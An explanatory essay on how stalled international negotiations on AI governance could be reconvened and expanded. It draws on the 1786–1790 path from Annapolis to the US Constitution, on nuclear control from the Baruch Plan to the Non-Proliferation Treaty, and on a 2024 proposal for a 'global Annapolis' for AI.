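# Reconvening and expanding stalled international AI governance negotiations

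## What it means to reconvene and expand a stalled negotiation

An international negotiation is a meeting, or a series of them, at which governments try to agree on common rules or common action. It stalls when a meeting ends without the result its organisers sought. The governments may then give up, or they may reconvene, which means calling the parties together again, in the same forum or a new one. Often they also expand the process by adding participants, subjects or powers. A thinly attended meeting on trade at Annapolis in 1786, for instance, led to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. (Few second meetings do so well.)

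Governments have met many times to discuss artificial intelligence (AI), but much of what they have agreed on is not binding. The best-known example is the series of AI summits held at Bletchley Park in 2023, then in Seoul and Paris, and in New Delhi in 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the summits' results as declarations, a network of safety institutes and voluntary commitments on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

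### Stakes, authority and participation

When a meeting fails and a later one succeeds, much of the reason is a change in what was at stake, who had authority to decide, and who took part.

The stakes are what the parties could gain or lose from an agreement or from its failure. In AI negotiations, they include risks that cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the gravest of these risks fall on all of humanity, including states that build no advanced AI. Competition is another reason to negotiate, because a government that fears losing a race may accept a limit only if its rival accepts the same one. Many states also want access to AI. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued in 2026 that developing countries care more about getting computing power, data and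 infrastructure than about writing their own rules. It found similar anxiety about access among middle powers, states such as Canada, Japan or India that have economic or diplomatic influence but do not lead in frontier AI. Fear of losing access has made middle powers less keen on strict rules, so concern about access can lead a government to negotiate but also keep it from signing.

Some governments reject binding rules outright, for several reasons. One is innovation. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose to, and China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outsiders. Governments can also object on grounds of sovereignty, even to a non-binding text. In a July 2025 statement on a United Nations cybersecurity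 report, the United States dissociated itself from references to the UN's development goals, which it regarded as a form of "soft global governance" at odds with its sovereignty (reproduced in Ebo and Prizeman, 2026, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*). Other governments hold that existing law is enough, and sceptics of new rules have stayed in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

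Authority is the power of a meeting or its delegates to commit governments, and it depends partly on rank. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their state without showing any papers. Other people normally need "full powers", a document in which the state names them to act for it. A delegate whom a state has accredited to a conference can adopt a treaty text there, but cannot bind the state on the basis of that accreditation alone. Authority also depends on the mandate, which sets out in writing what a negotiating body may discuss or conclude and by when. Leaders at a summit may therefore have the power to sign a treaty but no text to sign, even when a separate group of experts has a draft that it has no power to conclude.

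Participation covers which states and companies attend, sign and ratify, and whether those whose conduct matters most are among them. The number of participants alone can mislead. By Chatham House's figures, the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, and outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions. A treaty among all the other states would leave most frontier development unaffected, unless those states controlled something the two countries needed. Negotiators can begin with a small group or invite everyone, and either choice has drawbacks.

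### Four ways a meeting stalls

The most obvious failure is that necessary parties stay away, as most of the American states did at Annapolis. Those who attend can still talk, but any agreement they reach will lack the parties needed to carry it out.

Full attendance does not guarantee agreement. The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) meet periodically to review it, and their 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed outcome. Ebo and Prizeman trace the first failure to a dispute over a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. In 2022, Russia blocked consensus on the final day over language about Ukraine.

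Negotiations sometimes end in an agreement that binds nobody. Governments first envisaged the 2001 UN conference on small arms as the negotiation of a binding instrument, but they agreed on a political programme instead. The AI summit declarations look similar from outside, but they count as a stall only if the organisers wanted more than a shared statement.

Negotiators can conclude a treaty without the states whose participation matters most. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it voted against the treaty. The ban binds only the states that joined it, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

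Recognising the kind of stall does not yet explain it. The University of Cambridge, presenting the book *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations*, lists six possible causes that its contributors tested against real cases:

- a party prefers its alternative to any deal
- uncertainty feeds mistrust
- power is so evenly spread that nobody can dominate
- the institution has a design fault
- the parties worry about fairness
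- domestic pressure ties a government's hands

The balance of power and domestic pressure were the causes that came up most often, usually combined with others. Amrita Narlikar, who edited the book, criticizes diplomats for asking how to restart talks before asking why they stopped. That seems right, and it applies to expansion too. If a government can't sign because its own industry objects, inviting forty more countries won't remove that obstacle.

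### What a follow-up can change

The organisers of a second meeting can change the invitation list, the subject, the mandate, the rank of the delegates, the convening body and the decision rule.

The new invitation list can be shorter than the old one. At the World Trade Organization, where members expect consensus on any decision, some members have opened talks in smaller groups. *Consensus Decision-Making and Legislative Inertia at the WTO* treats this practice as the trigger for a renewed debate about how the organisation makes law. The agenda can also shrink or grow. Narlikar suggests that working around the polarising issue and settling side issues first may be just as effective, and easier. A wider agenda can help because a state that loses on one point can win on another. A stronger mandate lets delegates conclude what they could previously only discuss. Sending ministers in place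 of officials can help when nobody in the room has the authority to make a concession, but not when the ministers' governments disagree.

Changing the convening body tends to change several of these things at once. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes two versions. In "regime shifting", dissatisfied states move to another existing forum with a more favourable mandate and decision rules. In "competitive regime creation", they build a new institution. Either way, the dissatisfied coalition needs an outside option, meaning an alternative that would serve its interests, and powerful states find one more easily than weak states do. If others believe the coalition will use that option, the old institution should normally adapt, and nobody has to leave. A move becomes possible when others doubt the threat, or when a state or bureaucracy with a veto blocks the change anyway.

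Leaving reduces cooperation, since two rival institutions deliver less of it than one that works. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that accepting this loss proves the dissatisfied states are serious, which can open the way to a later accommodation between the institutions. That gain is conditional, however, and would come only after cooperation has already suffered.

### Consensus and majority voting

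The decision rule causes more argument than anything else a follow-up can change. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any participating state formally objects. This is easier to meet than unanimity, because a state can dislike a text, record its complaints and still let it pass. It can also dissociate itself from the parts it dislikes, as the United States did in July 2025, though Ebo and Prizeman worry that this encourages governments to pick and choose.

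Presiding officers have not always applied the consensus rule strictly. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the Mexican foreign minister overruled Bolivia's objection and declared consensus, to applause. DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* argues against this practice. If the chair may ignore a fixed number of objections, the conference has in effect adopted a voting rule. If no number is fixed, the chair may give a Russian objection more weight than a Bolivian one. Negotiators would also have less reason to accommodate a minority that they could later ignore. The commentary instead favours writing a backup vote into the rules in advance.

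The argument for consensus is that it keeps powerful states in the negotiations and gives the result legitimacy. But it also lets one state block an agreement, and other states that share its objections can avoid opposing the agreement openly. Even if the parties agree on a text, it may contain only what the least willing party would accept. Many UN bodies do vote. The First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted at its eightieth session, although its resolutions are not binding. But states often choose not to vote even when the rules allow it. The NPT review rules allow a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay, but the parties have never adopted a decision that way because most of them think a divided outcome would be politically weak.

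When a treaty text is blocked in one forum, states can take it to another and adopt it by vote. In 1996 Australia took the nuclear test-ban treaty from the Conference on Disarmament, a consensus body in Geneva, to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. India voted against it and could not be made to join, because each state still decides for itself whether to ratify. Ebo and Prizeman accordingly think that rules looser than consensus could suit some humanitarian norms, but that limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. Because so few states host frontier AI developers, a cap on frontier AI would presumably need those states' consent too.

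### From a declaration to compliance

A text becomes binding in steps, and governments can stop at any of them. The steps usually follow the order below, though many processes skip the declaration.

1. Governments issue a declaration. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, negotiators often choose this word deliberately to show that they intend no binding obligations, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. The label does not settle the matter. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, because Britain and China meant it to be one.
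2. They give a body a mandate to discuss. Delegates may exchange views and write reports, but they may not conclude rules. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons stayed at or near this step for more than a decade.
3. They give it a mandate to negotiate an instrument. Opponents often make their stand here, before a popular draft exists. The Conference on Disarmament has held no substantive negotiation for more than 25 years because its members cannot agree on a mandate.
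4. The negotiating states adopt a text. Adoption fixes the wording and binds nobody to the treaty's duties. By default every state that took part in the drafting must consent, but at an international conference two thirds of those present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.
5. States sign. For most large treaties a signature does not yet express consent to be bound. It does oblige the signatory to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.
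6. States ratify. Each government obtains whatever approval its own law requires, often from parliament, and then formally consents to be bound. It may attach a reservation, which excludes or changes some provisions for that state, if the treaty permits this and the reservation does not undermine the treaty's purpose.
7. The treaty enters into force once it reaches its threshold, usually a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by a particular category of states. This can take a while: the Vienna Convention on treaties dates from 1969 and took effect in 1980.
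8. The parties comply, or they do not. A treaty in force binds its parties, which must perform it in good faith and may not plead their domestic law as an excuse.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI shows that countries can sign a treaty without being bound by it. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), 18 countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026, but it was not yet binding on any of them.

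Some treaties are designed to go through much of this sequence more than once. A framework convention sets general duties and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later agreements, called protocols, so the parties in effect schedule their own reconvening. In the standard example, a 1985 convention on ozone set general objectives, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific obligations. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas) identifies three kinds of clause in the typical framework convention: objectives, broad but binding commitments (such as to take "measures"), and clauses creating standing bodies such as a conference of the parties and a secretariat.

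Framework conventions appeal to states because vague duties are easier to accept and members know they will have a seat when detailed bargaining starts. But the detailed rules may never follow. Villalobos and Maas concede that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and for AI they prefer a hybrid with a wide scope and specific duties wherever states already agree.

### Weak treaties and useful promises

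Even if an AI treaty is legally binding, a state could ratify it, comply fully and change very little. Villalobos and Maas consider most of the obligations in the Council of Europe's AI convention redundant because established international rules already impose them, and they criticise its exceptions for private actors, national security and defence.

A demanding treaty has a different problem, which is enforcement. Finke imagines a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system, signed by the NATO countries and China, none of which has the technical means to shut down another's data centres. The main deterrent to a great power breaking its word would then be the damage to its reputation. That is not always enough. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT and has nuclear weapons, even though the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

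Voluntary texts sometimes change what people do. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did not intend it to be binding in 1948, but some of its provisions may have become customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as obligatory. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) commit governments only to their best efforts, yet *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the European Union took the definition of an AI system in its AI Act from the OECD. Most major AI companies have also agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chatham House fairly describes that code as non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure, but the companies also had a legal reason to agree to it, because it sets out how to meet their obligations under a binding law.

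## From Annapolis to Philadelphia, 1786 to 1788

In 1786 the United States was a loose union of thirteen states. Its founding agreement, the Articles of Confederation, gave Congress no power to tax or regulate trade, and Congress could gain new powers only if every state legislature agreed. In 1781 Congress proposed an amendment that would let it collect a 5% duty on imports to help pay its war debts. Rhode Island refused, Virginia withdrew its approval, and the amendment failed. Congress proposed more amendments in 1783 and 1784, but none was approved by all thirteen legislatures, according to the historian Jack Rakove in *The Annapolis Convention*.

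In January 1786, Virginia's legislature instead appointed commissioners to discuss trade with commissioners from the other states, and invited them to meet in Annapolis, Maryland, that September.

### Twelve delegates at Annapolis

Twelve commissioners from New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Virginia attended. New Hampshire, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and North Carolina had appointed commissioners who did not arrive in time. The other four states, including Maryland, the host, had appointed none.

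The meeting opened on 11 September and closed on the 14th, while Rhode Island's two commissioners were still on the road. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina arrived after it ended. That was a strangely short wait for a national meeting, and the delegates may not have minded missing the latecomers. According to Rakove, the leading figures, including Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, already thought the country needed a real national government, which a modest trade deal would not have provided. Before the meeting, the Boston merchant Stephen Higginson had accused the men chosen for it of mixing "political objects" with commercial ones.

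Hamilton drafted the delegates' report, which is reproduced in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md., 11–14 September 1786* (2024). It argued that five states should not go ahead alone, because the delegates' instructions assumed that all the states would attend. Most of those instructions covered only trade, but New Jersey had told its delegates to consider "other important matters" as well, which the report called an improvement on the original plan. The report also argued that the power to regulate trade reached so far into the federal system that giving it to Congress would mean adjusting other parts of the system. It therefore recommended that the states send delegates with wider powers to Philadelphia on the second Monday of May 1787.

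The delegates admitted that they might be exceeding their instructions and asked for indulgence. They proposed more participants, a broader subject and a stronger mandate, but were cautious enough to keep the existing decision rule, under which Congress and every state legislature would have to approve whatever the Philadelphia convention produced.

### How a recommendation became a convention

Nobody had to act on the report. Congress referred it to a committee in October, over opposition from Massachusetts, and did nothing more that autumn. Even some supporters of a stronger government had doubts. John Jay, who ran the Confederation's foreign affairs, questioned whether state legislatures had the right to authorise changes to a constitution.

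Virginia went ahead anyway with an act of 23 November, drafted by Madison, that authorised seven delegates and explained why a convention would do better than Congress. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Virginia, 23 November 1786* (2024) shows that the reasons were practical, since ordinary business would interrupt Congress and some of the most useful people could not sit in it. The governor circulated the act to the other states. By 10 February 1787, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Delaware and Georgia had agreed to take part, using or paraphrasing the language of the Annapolis report. New Hampshire also chose delegates, but on condition that Congress approved the convention.

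Madison also wanted George Washington to attend the convention. According to Mount Vernon, the museum at his estate, Washington was reluctant, longed for retirement and regretted that no state east of New York had attended Annapolis. Madison still put his name at the head of Virginia's delegation. Washington conceded to Jay that the convention might not be legal "in strict propriety", but he favoured it and thought Congress could improve its appearance by recommending it. He led the Virginians to Philadelphia in May, and the convention made him its president.

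The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to the Actions of Congress in Calling for a Convention* (2024) attributes much of Congress's change of mind to unrest among indebted farmers. They surrounded the legislature in New Hampshire, beat sheriffs who came for taxes in Pennsylvania, and took up arms in Massachusetts in Shays's Rebellion. In February 1787 the committee in Congress endorsed the Annapolis report by one vote.

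The full Congress preferred a narrower text from Massachusetts. The resolution of 21 February, printed in *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787* (2024), kept the date and place the Annapolis delegates had chosen. But it limited the convention to the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles, and required Congress and the states to approve any changes. Eight states voted for it and Connecticut voted against. Madison, in *Notes on the Debates about Calling a Convention, 21 February 1787*, described the resolution's sponsor, Nathan Dane, as "at bottom unfriendly" to the whole plan. He added that many members expected the resolution to end the existing Confederation, and that some of them were pleased.

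The narrower mandate brought in more states. Massachusetts, New York, South Carolina, Connecticut and Maryland all chose delegates after Congress had acted, and New Hampshire chose its delegates again. Only Rhode Island refused. As at Annapolis, few delegates had come to Philadelphia by the appointed day, 14 May, but this time they waited. Madison recorded in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* that it took until the 25th for seven states to be present. In the end, 55 men from twelve states took part.

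### Nine states instead of thirteen

The convention discarded the Articles, wrote a new constitution, and changed the rule for adopting one. Without that change, the new constitution might not have been adopted. It would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that did so. Specially elected conventions, rather than the state legislatures, would ratify it. Congress sent the text to the states in September 1787 without having to endorse it.

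Under the old rule, even the smallest state could veto a change to the union, and it risked little by doing so. The new rule meant that a state that refused could be left outside a union its neighbours had joined, and each new ratification made that prospect worse.

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788. Nine were legally enough for the constitution to take effect, but Virginia and New York had not yet ratified, and a union without them would have been weak. William Ellery, a Rhode Island supporter of the constitution, reported a common opinion in his state that Rhode Island would hold out as long as it could but would have to join if New York did. Virginia and New York both ratified that summer, and the new government started work in 1789 with eleven member states.

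### The last two states

North Carolina's first ratifying convention met in the summer of 1788 and declined to ratify without amendments. Opponents of the Constitution disliked the proposed federal courts, among other things, and feared for the state's economy. By the time a second convention met in November 1789, Washington was president and Congress had proposed the amendments that became the Bill of Rights, which included some of the changes North Carolina had asked for. The second convention ratified by 194 votes to 77, according to a chronology from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (2023).

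Rhode Island took longer to ratify, partly for financial reasons. Its ruling Country party was paying off the state's war debt in paper money that had lost most of its value, and the new constitution banned state paper money. In a referendum in March 1788, voters rejected the constitution by 2,714 to 238, although supporters in Newport and Providence boycotted the vote. The legislature repeatedly refused to call a ratifying convention. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) covers the dispute in detail.

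By September 1789 the state had paid or cancelled its entire debt, so the Country party had less to protect. Congress had also set 15 January 1790 as the date for trade penalties to begin. Two days after that deadline, the governor's casting vote secured a convention, which met in March but adjourned without deciding.

In May 1790 the United States Senate voted 13 to 8, according to Voteview, for a bill to cut off Rhode Island's trade with the rest of the country by land and sea. Offenders would face fines and prison, and the state would owe $25,000 for its share of the old Confederation's expenses. Providence told its delegates to seek protection from Congress if the state convention failed to ratify the Constitution. The convention ratified it on 29 May by 34 votes to 32.

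The margin was only two votes, so the pressure may well have been decisive. The new governor told Washington that the pressure was unnecessary because opponents were already changing their minds, but the constitution's supporters in the state were less sure. In any case, Congress was pressing a small state that depended on trade with its neighbours and had already finished the debt programme it had been defending.

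### Did the delegates exceed their mandate?

Opponents of the constitution complained that the delegates had been sent to revise the Articles and had replaced them. The complaint has some force, but the delegates did not all have the same instructions. New York and Connecticut held theirs to the "sole and express purpose" in Congress's resolution. Virginia had authorised whatever alterations and further provisions might be necessary. The Independence Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Who Called the Constitutional Convention?* that Virginia's act was the real call, because seven states had accepted wide terms before Congress acted. (One of the seven was New Hampshire, whose acceptance was conditional.)

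That argument is a decent defence of the constitution's contents but a weaker one of the nine-state rule. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to the Actions of the States in Calling for a Convention* (2024) points out that Virginia, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Georgia, four of the first six states to choose delegates, required Congress to approve any changes. Delaware had also forbidden its delegates to give up the states' equal votes in Congress. Its delegates signed a constitution that kept equal votes only in the Senate, and Delaware then became the first state to ratify it.

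A better defence is that the convention bound nobody. Its delegates adopted a text, much as diplomats do at a treaty conference, and each state then decided for itself. But this does not answer Rhode Island's objection. In *Rhode Island's Reasons for Refusing to Appoint Delegates* (2024), a letter to Congress of September 1787, its legislature quoted the article that made the union "perpetual" and required every state's consent to any change. That reading of the Articles was hard to fault. The other states went ahead because they preferred a new union to the old rule, and Rhode Island could not stop them.

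### A global Annapolis for AI

People have applied this history to world politics before. James Brown Scott, in *James Madison's Notes of Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, related the notes to "a more perfect society of nations". In 2024 two campaigners, Rufo Guerreschi and the journalist Roberto Savio, wrote a proposal that applied it to AI. Guerreschi heads the Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva.

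Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...*, suggest that as few as seven diverse states could begin the process. They would design it and recruit dozens more states, then call an assembly to write a charter for AI and digital communications. The charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states ratified it. The United States and China could join at any stage, on equal terms or with somewhat more voting power. The members would also create a public-private consortium to build the most capable safe AI, so that states would gain something by joining before the two superpowers did.

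The essay gets some of the history slightly wrong. It cites the American convention as the precedent for a 65% threshold, but nine of thirteen is 69%, and it says state legislatures ratified the Constitution when state conventions did. More seriously, it does not say whether the charter would bind participants that had not ratified it. The Constitution did not bind states that had not ratified, and under ordinary treaty law the charter could not bind such participants either.

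The founding states were supposed to gather in Geneva on 12 and 13 June 2024. In *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, Guerreschi wrote that he was close to having five to seven of them, but only one small state proved willing to commit. *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* reported this result, and added that seven states and three leading American AI laboratories had shown some interest. Guerreschi postponed the summit. On 12 June the Trustless Computing Association instead held a two-hour "pre-summit" of experts, online and in southern Italy, where the G7 leaders were about to meet. Its *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* (2024) then set a new date in November and a target of three to seven states by the end of the year.

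This failure is weak evidence against the idea, since the campaign had one full-time volunteer and little money. But it points to a difference in authority. Virginia's legislature called the Annapolis meeting and every delegate there held a commission from his state, while Guerreschi first had to find governments willing to take part.

The American states also already belonged to a union, with a shared war behind them, common debts and a single Congress. That Congress's endorsement brought hesitant states to Philadelphia, and the new Congress that replaced it could threaten Rhode Island's trade and demand payment from it. A government that ignored an AI charter would not lose its place in an existing union. To give governments a reason to join, the initiative proposes a shared AI laboratory worth at least $15 billion, with temporary advantages for the first countries to join. That might attract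 small countries, but the sum is small compared with what American and Chinese developers spend.

The largest difference is that a 65% rule for AI would let a charter take effect without the two countries where most frontier development happens. Later coalitions without the superpowers have the same weakness. The nine-state rule, by contrast, took a veto away from states like Rhode Island, which the others could do without. Virginia, the most populous state, had started the process, and Pennsylvania was at Annapolis too. The thirteen states were also not rival great powers. Yonce's *The Annapolis Convention of 1786* (2019) argues that fear of Britain and Spain, both outside the union, helped push the states together, perhaps more than trade disputes among the states, which historians now think were less severe than contemporaries claimed. In AI, the rivals are the parties an agreement needs,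 and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes them as moving further apart.

Guerreschi's first plan allowed the United States and China to join last. His coalition now campaigns to persuade President Trump to co-lead an AI treaty with China, and the treaty would begin with those two countries.

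## Nuclear control from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The American states could form their union without Rhode Island, but after 1945 no agreement on nuclear weapons could work without both the United States, which had the only bombs, and the Soviet Union, which was building its own. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect states that complied from those that cheated. The commission could only make recommendations, and its reports went to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto.

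### Two plans in one week

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that might endanger world security, control the supply of uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other nuclear activities. It alone could research atomic explosives. Baruch argued that ownership would make inspection easier because, if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding anyone else running one would be sufficient warning.

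Baruch attached two conditions. First, no permanent member could use its veto to shield a violator from punishment. He thought a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, which left little time for debate. Second, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working, whereas the Authority would start bringing the world's uranium under its control early on.

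Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. His draft convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, give states three months to destroy their stocks, and give them six months to pass laws against violations, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. An Australian cable to Canberra, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, reported that he left the prevention of harmful uses to a committee. In July Gromyko added that each state would punish offenders within its own borders. The Dutch delegate replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells, according to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal* in Papers Past.

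Each side's plan required the other to act first. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs and trust Soviet courts to prevent new ones. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its veto on punishment while the Americans were still armed.

The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn. Documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control within the Security Council system, where the veto would presumably still have applied. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have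 given it up. If Gromyko was right, the Baruch Plan would have failed however it was drafted.

### The vote and the suspension

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and nobody voted against it. Gromyko again demanded an early ban on atomic weapons, but the majority said a ban should be part of a wider control treaty, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

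The commission got no closer to agreement, and in May 1948 it recommended suspending its own work. Gromyko told the UN Security Council that the serious difficulties had been clear the year before. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan and asked the commission to continue, but it stopped meeting in July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. In January 1952, when the Assembly set up a new Disarmament Commission, Soviet delegates accepted that a ban and international control could take effect at the same time. A US government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, records this concession and the limits the Soviet Union still wanted on the control body.

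### Eisenhower's narrower proposal

President Eisenhower changed the subject of negotiation on 8 December 1953, when he proposed that the main nuclear powers give uranium and fissionable material (the kind that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency, which would store and distribute it for peaceful uses such as electricity. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account written for the later conference, notes his view that the plan could start without the suspicions that worldwide inspection aroused.

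The Soviet government at first wanted a promise not to use nuclear weapons before it would discuss the agency. It also made the fair technical objection that power reactors also produce material for bombs, so spreading reactors could spread weapons. In the summer of 1954 the United States decided to go ahead even if the Soviet Union did not join. It began with Britain and Canada, then added France, Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal, mostly because they produced uranium. Officials considered inviting Brazil and India, but thought a group of eight was already rather large for drafting.

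In August 1955 the eight sent their draft to the 84 states that belonged to the UN or its specialised agencies. They had planned to collect comments, finish the text themselves and let the others accede. Many governments objected that this gave them too little say, so the eight promised a full conference and invited Brazil, India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union to join the drafting. The Soviet Union had already offered 50 kilograms of fissionable material, and it accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation after experts met in Geneva for a week to discuss inspection.

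The enlarged group of twelve met in Washington from February to April 1956 and agreed on a new draft, with reservations from four members. The group invited 87 states to the conference, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. It did not invite Communist China, which tested a nuclear bomb in 1964.

### The 1956 conference

The conference opened in New York on 20 September with 82 participating states, according to *Atoms for Peace* by Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators. All of them supported the final text of the agency's statute on 23 October, although *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) puts the number of states that adopted it at 81. Seventy states signed it three days later, and Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, lists them.

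The decision rule favoured the drafters, because changing the text required a two-thirds majority, or about 55 votes. In a confidential American memorandum, *Observations on the IAEA Conference*, Smith (1956) noted that delegates adopted about half of the roughly sixty amendments they voted on, but none that the United States opposed. The smaller states still won more powers for the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, but the Board of Governors, where the nuclear suppliers were sure of seats, kept control of most decisions.

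About half of the debate concerned safeguards, the checks meant to stop a state from diverting nuclear material to weapons. India led the opposition, objecting that the agency could dispose of the plutonium a country's reactors produced and so would have lasting power over that country's economy. Under the compromise, states could keep what they needed for research or for reactors existing or under construction, but the agency would still monitor it.

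The statute needed eighteen ratifications to take effect, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, according to the text published by the NUS Centre for International Law. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, by which time 26 states had ratified it (World Nuclear News, *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary*, 2017). Canada and France both deposited their ratifications that day, according to the United Nations treaty record (1957).

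### What the founders gave up

The new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was much more limited than Baruch's Authority. Its main job was to promote nuclear energy, and it did not own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. As Bechhoefer and Stein explained, a state accepted safeguards only when it asked the agency for help with a project or volunteered, not by ratifying the statute. Inspectors then had remarkably strong powers, with access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. But if they found a violation, the Board could do little beyond withdrawing help, suspending the offender and reporting it to the UN, where the Security Council veto still applied.

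Smith doubted that the safeguards would apply to many countries. America's friends expected to get reactors faster through bilateral deals, the Soviet bloc had its own arrangements, and India hoped to soon need no outside help. He thought the acceptance of controls might prove "somewhat illusory". By 1957 there was also no early prospect of fulfilling Eisenhower's larger hope for the agency. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that it was intended mainly to reduce the superpowers' stocks of bomb material until neither could launch a knockout strike.

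The concessions explain why the Soviet Union could join despite its reported "complete skepticism" about the agency's effectiveness (National Security Archive, 2017). It did not have to give up any weapons or admit inspectors to its plants. The agency was still useful later, because it already had inspectors and a legal procedure when the superpowers found a stronger reason to use them.

### Matching drafts and the 1968 treaty

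That reason was the spread of nuclear weapons. Bechhoefer and Stein had already suggested in 1957 that both superpowers might prefer a world with three nuclear-armed states to one with more than eighty. France tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty against further spread, but the drafts conflicted over NATO. The United States was considering a nuclear-missile fleet crewed by several allies, including West Germany, and the Soviet Union would not accept a German share in nuclear weapons.

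The United States let the fleet project lapse. It then agreed with the Soviet Union on wording that banned any transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, but did not affect American weapons that stayed in Europe under American control. On 24 August 1967 the two countries presented separate but identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on safeguards blank because West Germany and its European partners wanted to keep their own inspection system, and the Soviet Union did not trust them to inspect themselves. In January 1968 the two countries filled in the article in revised drafts, which let states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group.

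The superpowers could not simply impose this text on everyone else, since the treaty's purpose was to bind states without nuclear weapons. Those states wanted something in return, and several of their demands went into the drafts:

- a right to peaceful nuclear technology, with a promise of help from states that had it
- a duty on all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, which had been only a preamble aim in the 1967 drafts
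- the review conferences
- an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it

The General Assembly commended the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It entered into force in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it.

The NPT made safeguards obligatory for its non-nuclear members. Each had to conclude an agreement with the IAEA covering all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether or not the agency had supplied it. The five recognised nuclear powers had no such duty. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme that earlier inspections had missed.

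### How far the comparison holds for AI

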